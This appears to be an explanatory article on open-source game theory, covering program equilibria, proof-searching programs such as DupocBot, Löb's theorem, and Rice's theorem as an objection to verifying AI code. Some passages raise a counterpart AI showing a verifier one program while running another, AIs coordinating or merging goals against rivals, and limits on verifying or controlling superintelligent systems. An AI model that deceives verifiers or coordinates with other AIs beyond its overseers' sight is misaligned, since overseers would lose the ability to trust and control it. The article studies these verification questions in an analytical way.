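# Refusing to cooperate with unreadable code: whether a superintelligence can verify a counterpart, and why the counterpart would rewrite itself to be checked

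## The problem of dealing with a program you can read but not understand

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. Ordinary game theory assumes that players can't see each other's inner workings. When they can, agents that would otherwise betray each other can sometimes make a deal that holds without courts, reputations or repeated encounters. Most results in the field assume that a program can learn something useful from the code it reads. But it may learn nothing from a very large or very strange program. One proposal is to refuse to cooperate until the other program has rewritten its code in a form that the first program can check.

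Suppose two automated agents run data centres for rival companies. Each has spare disk space when the other is short of it, and both companies would profit if each agent opened its disks to the other. Each company would profit even more if its agent used the other's disks and kept its own shut. The agents will never deal again and must set their access rules at the same moment, but they swap source code first. The first agent's code is a page of plain rules, and the second's is a neural network, several billion numbers long. The first agent can read every one of those numbers and still cannot tell whether the second will open its disks. The disk-sharing example comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which gave the subject one of its central terms; the neural network is an addition.

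### The dilemma when neither side can see

The two agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Opening the disks counts as cooperating, and keeping them shut counts as defecting. Each agent cares only about its own payoff. Each cell in the table lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
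| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating while the other defects. Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same problem.

If the first agent can see nothing of the second, it can go through the cases. If the second agent cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the second agent defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection is better either way, so game theorists call it dominant. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) gives two more arguments for defecting. Defection guarantees a minimum payoff (1 in this game) that cooperation does not, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The second agent can reason in the same way, so both end up with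 1 when both could have had 3.

Promises don't help, because they don't change the payoffs in the table. Playing a fixed, known number of rounds doesn't help either. The last round is a one-shot dilemma, so both sides defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure any later cooperation, so both sides defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Letting the programs read each other

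In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then picks a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes this game for two players who draw their programs from a common set, in which every program reaches a decision against every other. The notation run(p‖q) means the move that program p makes after reading program q. If the players submit p and q, each player gets the payoff that the payoff table assigns them for the moves run(p‖q) and run(q‖p).

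A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs from which neither player gains by switching alone. If U₁(p, q) is the first player's payoff, the pair (p*, q*) is a program equilibrium when U₁(p*, q*) ≥ U₁(p, q*) for every program p that the first player could have submitted, and likewise for the second player. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Reading code allows equilibria with better outcomes, but mutual defection is still possible, because two programs that ignore their input and always defect also form an equilibrium.

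An obvious way to use the other program's code is to run it and see what it does. Howard considered this and saw the trouble: if both programs do it, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. (He therefore required every program to answer within a time limit. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a language without loops.)

Neither Howard's solution nor Tennenholtz's involves prediction. The program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

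Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program instead, the texts no longer match, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a cooperative program equilibrium. The dominance argument fails here because it compares the first player's options while holding the second player's move fixed. In a program game, that move can depend on which program the first player submitted.

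Howard showed how a program can compare another program's text with its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. His algorithm, written in ordinary English, consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest of it is that passage in quotation marks, so only an identical program passes. An appendix to his paper implements the same check in 37 lines of BASIC.

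Howard also considered how the program would fare in a population. If five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect each play every other program once, then with the payoffs above, each CliqueBot gets 3 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

Tennenholtz went further, proving that the trick works in any game with finitely many players and moves. Programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others set out to punish it. In the disk-sharing game, that minimum is 1. The theorem therefore covers lopsided deals as well as fair ones. If the agreed program has the first agent defect half the time while the second always cooperates, the first averages 4 and the second 1.5. Neither gains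 by switching programs, because that would bring it 1 at best.

### Why it fails between strangers

The two data-centre agents cannot use CliqueBot as they stand, because different companies wrote them at different times for different jobs, and their texts do not match. Howard also saw this problem. Anyone can copy his program and add a few spaces to one line, creating a second type that cooperates with its own copies but defects against the first, although the two do not differ in substance. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another example in Filan's podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs will defect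 against each other. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

If the programmers can talk beforehand, they can agree on one text, and the problem disappears. In the other cases, which are probably most of the interesting ones, the equilibrium looks doubtful. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged it fragile and unlikely to come about in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, judged the whole family of equilibria that Tennenholtz built in the same way.

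Some patches let a program recognise counterparts that aren't exact copies of it. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that a program uses to play the dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else and still recognise each other. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, generalised Howard's program to also recognise programs similar to itself. One could also give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues objected in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the people who wrote any two cooperating programs would then have to have anticipated each other.

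Howard's subroutine patch is already a step towards the rewriting proposal, because it lets agents with very different code cooperate, provided each has put one part of itself in a form the other can recognise.

### From a philosophical puzzle to AIs that swap code

The idea began as an argument about people. In the 1960s the conflict theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position must make the same choice, just as two good students doing the same sum get the same answer. Each should then see that the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality, and it remains controversial. To avoid what he called the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the people with programs. He credited the economist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of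 players who wear their own code numbers on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore continued to regard cooperation in the dilemma as irrational.

Just before his paper went to press, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the setting in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz became interested in it through internet commerce, where programs were already bidding in auctions for their owners. He introduced the name "program equilibrium" and the general theorem.

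Participants in online forums on decision theory and AI then applied the same set-up to advanced AIs. They assumed that such AIs might know each other's source code, and asked whether they would cooperate even in a single encounter. This is a strong assumption. LaVictoire and colleagues conceded that full access to another agent's code would be unusual even among artificial agents, but defended it as a limiting case worth studying. Oesterheld takes the assumption more literally, giving the example of an organisation that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to various charities. The organisation could publish the system's code and tell the others to read it.

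Publishing the code only helps if the others can use it. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive partial information about their opponents. In their model, a program that receives the same information about every opponent is in effect playing the ordinary dilemma. The first data-centre agent is close to that position. The billions of numbers it reads differ between opponents, but it can't connect those differences with whether the disks will open.

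### What counts as a check

The verifier is the agent that reads the code and decides whether to cooperate, and the counterpart is the agent whose code it reads. In a real exchange each agent would probably play both roles, but it is easier to follow one direction at a time.

Code is opaque if the verifier cannot establish its relevant behaviour with the time and methods it has. Opacity therefore depends on who is reading and what the reader wants to know. The neural network may be opaque to an agent made of a page of rules but clear to a more capable one. A reader may also find it easy to predict the network's memory use but be unable to predict what it will do about the disks. Code is checkable if its author has written it so that a reader can confirm a stated property of its behaviour, for instance by going through an attached proof line by line. Following a proof is usually much easier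 than finding one, so the author of a checkable program does the harder part of the work.

Here, a counterpart is trustworthy if it is certain to keep its side of the deal in question, even if its values are bad or differ from the verifier's. The second data-centre agent could be trying to drive the first company out of business and still be trustworthy about tonight's disks, if its code guarantees that they open.

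A check for a property is sound if it never passes a program that lacks the property, and complete if it passes every program that has it. CliqueBot's text comparison is a sound check for "this program will cooperate with me", because an exact copy of CliqueBot cooperates when it meets another copy. It is far from complete, because it rejects every cooperative program whose text is different. An unsound check is more dangerous than an incomplete one to the agent that relies on it. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

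In the dilemma, a verifier that passes a defector gets 0 instead of 1. If it rejects a conditional cooperator, which opens its disks only to an agent that opens its own, it gets 1 instead of 3. A verifier that rejects every program never passes a defector, but it amounts to always defecting. A useful verifier has to pass some programs, so later work replaced comparing program texts with searching for proofs, as in DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

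### The rewriting demand

The rewriting demand is the verifier's policy of refusing to cooperate until the counterpart rewrites its code in a form the verifier can check.

1. Both agents do better if both keep the deal than if neither does. Each gets 3 instead of 1, however much their goals conflict elsewhere.
2. The counterpart's present code is opaque to the verifier.
3. The counterpart can produce a checkable version of itself, or of whatever part of it will carry out the deal, and that version can still do what the deal requires.
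4. The verifier has a sound check for whether a program will keep the deal, and the rewritten code passes it.
5. The code that the verifier checks is the code that will act.
6. The verifier will defect if no code passes and cooperate if some does, and the counterpart knows this.
7. Rewriting the code and letting the verifier read it cost the counterpart less than the deal is worth to it. With the payoffs above, that means less than 2.
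8. Therefore the counterpart does better to rewrite, which brings 3 minus the cost, than to refuse, which brings 1 at most. The verifier can then cooperate without risk of exploitation, and it never has to understand the original program.

The same incentive makes CliqueBot work, but CliqueBot accepts only one exact text, while here the counterpart may submit anything that passes the check. For the argument to hold, the counterpart must pursue its own goals competently and want the payoff of 3, but it needs no goodwill. It must also be sure of the verifier's policy, so at least that part of the verifier has to be readable.

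The third premise is disputed because a highly capable agent may have no checkable version that is equally capable. Sceptics about verification attack the fourth, often by citing Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no procedure can correctly judge such a property for every possible program. The fifth is open to a more physical objection, that a counterpart could display one program and run another. Disagreement over the seventh concerns the resources the rewriting takes, the losses a counterpart risks once a rival has read its code, and whether an agent that meant to cooperate all along has any reason to accept these burdens. The burdens depend on how much of the code the verifier needs to see, which could be all of it or only the few lines that open the disks.

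## The case for refusing until the code is rewritten

### Why an agent would make its own code easy to read

The argument for demanding a rewrite appeared in a 2012 forum exchange, in reply to a sceptic who thought reading another agent's code would be of little use. The sceptic assumed that predicting the other agent meant simulating it, which leads to the endless loop Howard had noticed. The reply was that simulation is only one way to reason about a program. A proof about a program shows how it behaves in a whole range of situations without anyone having to run it.

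The sceptic replied that no method of proof can work on every program. The other side agreed, and argued that this is why an agent that wants others to cooperate with it will prefer to write its code to make proofs about it as easy as possible. An agent reading others' code won't be able to cooperate with some of them, either because they are irrational or because their code is too hard for it to follow. It will lose some deals that would have benefited both sides, but it can still deal with everyone else.

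On this view the verifier's task is much easier, because its method only has to work on programs whose authors want it to work. But an agent could also make its code easy to check so that others believe its threats. The first data-centre agent could insist on the lopsided deal described earlier, in which it opens its disks only half the time, by proving that it will keep them shut altogether unless the second agent always opens its own.

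The sceptic worried that an agent might lose some of its abilities by simplifying itself, and that it can't prepare its code for a reader without knowing how the reader will read it. The two agents could perhaps explain their methods to each other before rewriting themselves, but a rewrite that suits one reader may not suit the next. The reply to the second worry was only that an agent can at least refrain from obscuring its code on purpose. The proof-searching programs described below address this second worry better, because each one's published source code includes its method of reading.

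### Competition from agents that can make deals

A 2019 forum discussion added the argument that competition will favor AIs that coordinate well with one another. AI designers, or some later selection process, will be able to try far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans are. Designers will aim for this ability because it gives an advantage over rivals.

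The discussion applied this to agents whose goals are too tangled up with the rest of their neural networks to separate out. A rival might be almost as intelligent but keep its goals in a distinct part of its code. Two such rivals could combine their goals and act as a single agent, and the tangled agents would lose ground to them. If this is right, an agent that refuses to rewrite itself risks losing more than one deal, because it competes with agents that can make deals with one another.

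An example from the discussion shows how much an enforceable agreement can be worth. Suppose two countries, A and B, know that A would defeat B in a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the numbers. But if nothing enforces the agreement, A will go to war when it loses the roll. B's chance of being taken over then rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has little reason to agree to the die. If A were a program, it could show B a proof that it would accept the result.

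A critic in the same discussion pointed out that evolution often favours organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. The reply was that the argument applied only to cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. Another critic thought that AIs might be worse than humans at keeping agreements, since a program that can copy itself anywhere is hard to punish, and AIs with very different ways of thinking may find one another unpredictable. These problems give verifiers a reason to insist on a check, but they also make the check harder to carry out. A weaker point in the competitive argument is its assumption that some agents will be both easy to read and nearly as capable as the rest, for which nobody in the discussion offered evidence.

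*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) proposes that an artificial general intelligence might have reason to change its own goals if that made it better at cooperating and bargaining. Rewriting code so that it can be checked is a smaller change, because the counterpart keeps its goals.

### A program that defects unless it finds a proof

An early forum puzzle, *AI cooperation in practice*, turned the policy into a program. The program has access to its own source code and, before choosing a move, generates and checks every possible proof up to some limit. Earlier such programs had relied on the two players being the same. The puzzle was whether programs as different as "a human-created AI versus an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI" would cooperate.

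*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) works out what several programs like this do when they interact. The central one, DupocBot, has a built-in limit, k, on the length of proofs and works as follows.

1. DupocBot(k) receives the counterpart's source code.
2. It goes through every string of text up to k characters long, in alphabetical order.
3. It passes each string to a proof checker, which tests whether the string is a valid proof that this counterpart will cooperate with DupocBot(k).
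4. If one of the strings passes, DupocBot(k) cooperates. If none does, it defects.

The proofs use a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). Logicians can represent any program as a statement about numbers, so the players don't need to share a programming language.

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the counterpart will cooperate. If the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and the counterpart runs the code it handed over, then the counterpart does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a defector, and its payoff in the disk-sharing game never falls below 1. This holds however the counterpart works and however clever it is.

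DupocBot's search is sound but incomplete, because a counterpart may be certain to cooperate even though every proof of this is longer than k. Critch and colleagues illustrated the effect of the limit with a more lenient program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the counterpart will defect. CupodBot with a limit of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the necessary proof is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

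### Why two copies cooperate

If DupocBot meets its own copy, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Each proof seems to require a proof about the other's proof, and so on forever, so both searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks what would happen. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

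The two copies cooperate if k is large enough, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The formal system can prove from DupocBot's code that if C has a proof within the limit, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system like this can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C.

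The proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Leaving the length limit aside for now, the proof goes like this.

1. Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence that refers to its own provability. Use it to build a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then C is true".
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The formal system can check that proof line by line, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Put this together with Ψ itself, and the result is a proof of C. So if Ψ has a proof, C has a proof.
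3. DupocBot's code guarantees that if C has a proof, C is true. Combined with the previous step, this means that if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But that is exactly the sentence Ψ, so these steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and it follows that C is true. The formal system can carry out all of this reasoning, so it has a proof of C.

The result is one finite text that each copy finds in its search. Neither copy has to run the other or follow an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

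The ordinary version of Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but DupocBot searches only for proofs up to a limited length. The 2022 paper therefore relies on a version that Critch had earlier proved for limited searches. It requires the length limit to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k. DupocBot's limit is k itself, which grows far faster, so above some threshold value of k the proof fits within the limit and the copies cooperate.

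Two copies of CliqueBot also cooperate, but DupocBot cooperates with programs other than its own copies. Roughly speaking, it cooperates with any program that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. One example is CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of the weaker claim that *if* it cooperates, the counterpart will too. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate when k is large, and so do CIMCIC and DupocBot. A counterpart that has to rewrite itself for DupocBot therefore has a choice of programs, some of which also protect it against counterparts that defect.

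Critch and colleagues also described a version for counterparts whose behaviour is partly random. It searches for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For q of at least one half and a large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95. This version sometimes loses to a defector, so it lacks the original's absolute guarantee.

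### What the counterpart gains by rewriting itself

Suppose the first data-centre agent runs DupocBot and searches for proofs of up to one million characters. The second agent's neural network would open its disks to the first agent, but the shortest proof of this is 40 million characters long. The first agent's search fails, so it keeps its own disks shut. The second agent gets 0, the worst payoff in the game, and the first gets 5.

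A competent agent that has read DupocBot's code won't stay in that position. If it leaves its network as it is and defects, it gets 1. It can instead hand the decision about the disks to a short program that cooperates with DupocBot and can be proved to do so in 200,000 characters. DupocBot then finds that proof and cooperates.

| The second agent's choice | DupocBot's move | Payoff to DupocBot | Payoff to the second agent |
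|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its opaque code and cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps its opaque code and defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrites its code and cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Rewrites its code and defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

Rewriting therefore raises the second agent's maximum payoff from 1 to 3, minus whatever it loses by rewriting. The verifier doesn't have to announce its demand, because DupocBot is only a few lines long. A counterpart can read the code to see what DupocBot will accept and submit a suitable program.

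Critch and colleagues described this incentive in general terms. DupocBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify within its limit, so opponents with tangled "spaghetti code" go unrewarded even if they would cooperate. It also cooperates with programs that themselves reward easily verified cooperation, so the incentive can spread from one agent to another. DupocBot is never exploited, so it can keep to this policy without risk.

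As described, DupocBot's search is too slow to be practical, because the number of strings it has to try grows exponentially with their length. But Critch and colleagues noted that if the proof of cooperation between two copies happens to be the first string on the list, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. Their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a counterpart could hand over its proof along with its code, and the verifier would only have to check it. They also conjectured that, with a better search method, an ordinary home computer could run two DupocBots through to mutual cooperation. They left this as an open problem, along with how far the two programs could differ before it stopped working.

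The incentive has no hold on a party that doesn't want the deal. If the second company has no use for more disk space, its agent loses nothing when the verifier keeps its disks shut. A program that always defects, whatever it reads, won't respond either. What DupocBot can do about such counterparts is limit the damage to the 1 that it would have got anyway. (Among parties that do want the deal, the terms on which complying pays are a separate matter.)

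### Whether the pressure would spread

If DupocBots rewarded readable partners, a population that included some DupocBots might eventually consist entirely of agents that reward readability. Critch and colleagues thought this plausible and posed finding the conditions for it as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues have since simulated populations of this kind with eight short programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Programs met at random, and each became more common when it earned more than the average. (The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0.) Each population started with randomly drawn proportions of the programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was sometimes the only survivor, but more often it survived alongside TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates.

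All three programs do equally well when each is the only program in its population, but they differ in which invaders they can resist. A defector can invade a population that always cooperates, and another program in the set can invade a population of TitForTatBots. Against a population of DupocBots, no program in the set earned more than DupocBot did. When the set was enlarged to ten programs, 97.5% of the starting populations still reached full cooperation.

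This is good evidence that DupocBot can compete successfully among programs that exploit one another. It is much weaker evidence for the pressure to rewrite, because the eight programs were all short and none could alter itself. Programs that earned little became rarer, which is closer to the competitive argument of 2019 than to an agent seeing what it is losing and changing its code. In other experiments, the programs had only partial information about one another, and cooperation generally rose with the amount they had.

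### CupodBot and the cost of leniency

Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, whereas two DupocBots cooperate. This is surprising because CupodBot seems friendlier. It cooperates by default and never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that its counterpart will defect. The proof that two CupodBots defect against each other is the one given above, with defection in place of cooperation. If a CupodBot proves that its copy will defect, it defects, and by Löb's theorem a prediction that would come true if proved is provable.

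Critch and colleagues drew a lesson from this for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to expect a betrayal. If they reveal their inner workings while each is still prepared to defect on evidence that the other will, each may take the other's suspicion as confirming its own. They suggested that an institution about to become transparent consider first adopting DupocBot's policy of cooperating once it knows the other side will. This lesson is an analogy, since the theorem is about programs that search for formal proofs.

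The outcome when DupocBot meets CupodBot was harder to establish, and Critch and colleagues left it open. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, with cooperation and defection swapped, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. If so, DupocBot must be the one that defects, since nobody can exploit it. But the symmetry is not exact, because swapping the two moves in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

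Duclaux and colleagues settled how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other in a formal system designed to be exactly symmetric. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that assigns the numbers 0 and 1 to the symbols without fixing which gets which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's mirror-image search does. This means the two programs make opposite moves, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The result holds for every value of k, but only in this system and others with the same symmetry.

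In the disk-sharing game, DupocBot would get 5 and CupodBot 0. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot finds no proof of this within the limit. This is a proven case of the situation in the invented example, and it doesn't involve a neural network. CupodBot's code is as short as DupocBot's, but its behaviour is hard to verify. It cooperates only when its search for a proof of defection fails, and showing that no such proof exists may take more characters than DupocBot allows. If CupodBot's owner replaced it with a copy of DupocBot, and k were large enough, the owner's payoff would rise from 0 to 3.

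### Proofs that a computer has checked

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines and took around two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, but AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so readers don't have to trust the agents. They still have to trust that ten of the definitions, together with an existing library of formal logic, describe the intended programs.

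Duclaux and colleagues used machine-checked proofs to show what the programs would do. They didn't run the programs because the searches, though finite, are far too long to complete.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper. Critch and colleagues had defined a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the counterpart to defect. They offered its meeting with a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that DIMCID defects instead. DIMCID looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, my counterpart will defect". This counterpart never defects, so the statement can be true only if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. DIMCID is in effect looking for a proof that it will defect, and it defects if it finds one. This is another self-fulfilling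 prediction, and it makes a rule meant for self-defence exploit a harmless partner.

An agent that follows the 2012 advice and makes its code easy to prove things about could make the same kind of mistake about itself. Its owner may publish a short, clear program and still be wrong about what it does.

### When a cooperator depends on a failed search

For some pairs of programs, nobody yet knows the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues gave the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects against CupodBot and cooperates with everyone else. It searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its counterpart is CupodBot. Against DupocBot this search always fails, because DupocBot is not CupodBot and a sound system cannot prove a false statement, so CupodTrollBot always cooperates with DupocBot.

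DupocBot still has to prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. It can easily prove that it is not CupodBot, since their texts differ. But CupodTrollBot cooperates because it found no proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and to show that no such proof exists within k characters, the formal system has to prove its own consistency up to that length. It can do so for any given k, but the proof may be longer than k characters, and whether a short enough one exists is an open question in logic.

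If the proof fits, both programs cooperate and each gets 3. Otherwise, DupocBot defects against a program that is certain to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues had the same difficulty with two pairings in their population study. They first assumed that the proofs don't fit. When they repeated the analysis assuming that they do, full cooperation still emerged from 95.9% of the starting populations.

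CupodTrollBot is small enough for its author to see which step causes the difficulty, and changing that step could remove it. The program could compare the counterpart's text directly with CupodBot's instead of searching for a proof that the counterpart is CupodBot. For large k, it would make the same moves as before against every counterpart. But its decision would now depend on a comparison that always gives a definite answer, and DupocBot could confirm that answer by working through the comparison.

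## The case that opaque code cannot be verified

A verifier that must accept code as written can't count on the kind of repair that would help CupodTrollBot. Sceptics argue that such a verifier will learn very little from reading the code, and they usually cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. "Cooperates with me" is semantic, but "is at most 100 lines long" is not. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

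The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose an algorithm H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

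*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof of Rice's theorem from this result. For the property "cooperates with me", the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a checker R can always tell whether a program will cooperate with the verifier.
2. Take any program M and any input w, and suppose someone wants to know whether M finishes on w.
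3. Write a new program T that ignores the verifier's code, runs M on w, and cooperates if M ever finishes.
4. If M finishes, T cooperates. If M runs forever, T never opens its disks, which amounts to defecting.
5. R's verdict on T therefore also settles whether M finishes on w. R would solve the halting problem, so R can't exist.

The general proof has the new program imitate some program that has the property, where T simply cooperates. (If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it instead.)

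T can be very short. For example, M could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A verifier could understand every line of this T and still be unable to tell whether the disks will open.

### Why the theorem doesn't stop a cautious verifier

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, a forum post, used this to object to arguments that assume one agent can analyse another's code and discover how it makes decisions. Its writer had met many such arguments while reading about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI blackmails people in its past. The writer objected that no agent can reliably analyse arbitrary code in this way, even if the two agents are clones, and wondered whether this made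 the blackmail impossible.

Others pointed out that the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not proofs about particular programs. The halting problem has no general solution, for example, but a program containing only the instruction "return 0" obviously finishes. Programming languages such as Idris and Coq have built-in checks that accept a program only if it is certain to finish. Another reply was that the objection proves too much, since it would mean that nobody could show anything about any program.

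Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could guarantee control over a superintelligent machine, because a general method for doing so would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Fox disagreed in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He argued that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, and that it may still be logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is, say, moral or contained.

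The demand that a counterpart rewrite itself doesn't depend on who is right about this. Rice's theorem rules out a check for cooperation that is both sound and complete over all programs, but a verifier that may reject any program it can't prove cooperative needs only a sound check. DupocBot works this way. If it met the program T described above, it would search for a proof up to its length limit, find none and refuse to cooperate. CliqueBot avoids the theorem by checking only whether the other program's text matches its own, which any computer can do.

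### The price of accepting only proofs

A sound verifier has to reject some honest counterparts, as DupocBot did with CupodBot. A better verifier would find more proofs, but *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that no fixed, sound verifier can certify every system that complies with a rule if the systems' Kolmogorov complexity can grow without limit, however much computing power the verifier has. A system's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

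Complexity alone doesn't make a program impossible to verify, though. Adding a million unused random characters to a one-line program that always cooperates makes its text extremely complex by this measure, but the proof that it cooperates is as short as before.

A verifier that has to learn its check from experience may also make many mistakes along the way. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies systems that learn to judge step-by-step reasoning. The learner starts with a finite set of candidate checks and finds out which to trust by judging one example after another. If it is allowed both to approve bad reasoning and to reject good reasoning, the number of mistakes it makes need grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If it must never approve bad reasoning, it may in the worst case make one mistake fewer than there are candidates, all of them wrongful rejections. For 1,024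 candidates, that means about 10 mistakes in the first case and up to 1,023 in the second.

Insisting on proof may therefore seem foolish. Suppose the verifier can prove nothing about a counterpart but is 90% confident that the counterpart is a conditional cooperator and not a defector. Opening the disks yields an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and refusing yields 1. With these payoffs, opening them is better whenever the verifier's confidence is above one third.

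This changes when betrayal is more damaging. If a verifier that cooperated with a defector got −97 instead of 0, it would have to be more than 98% confident. That confidence also has to be justified even when the counterpart knows how the verifier reaches it. A verifier that cooperates with anything that looks cooperative gives defectors a reason to look cooperative, as the winner did in the early tournament that Oesterheld recalled. A proof of cooperation doesn't have this weakness, because a defector can't produce a valid one.

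### Sound, complete and fast: any two of the three

Gumbau Mezquita gives one of the most sweeping recent versions of the sceptics' case, arguing that no method for verifying a general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

If the AI has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a check that is sound and complete. Real machines are finite, so an exhaustive search of any one of them would eventually give the right answer, but in the worst case it would take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, where a best move exists in each of about 10⁴⁴ positions, but no computer could work through them all. If the guarantee has to cover every possible finite machine, a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 makes the question undecidable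 again.

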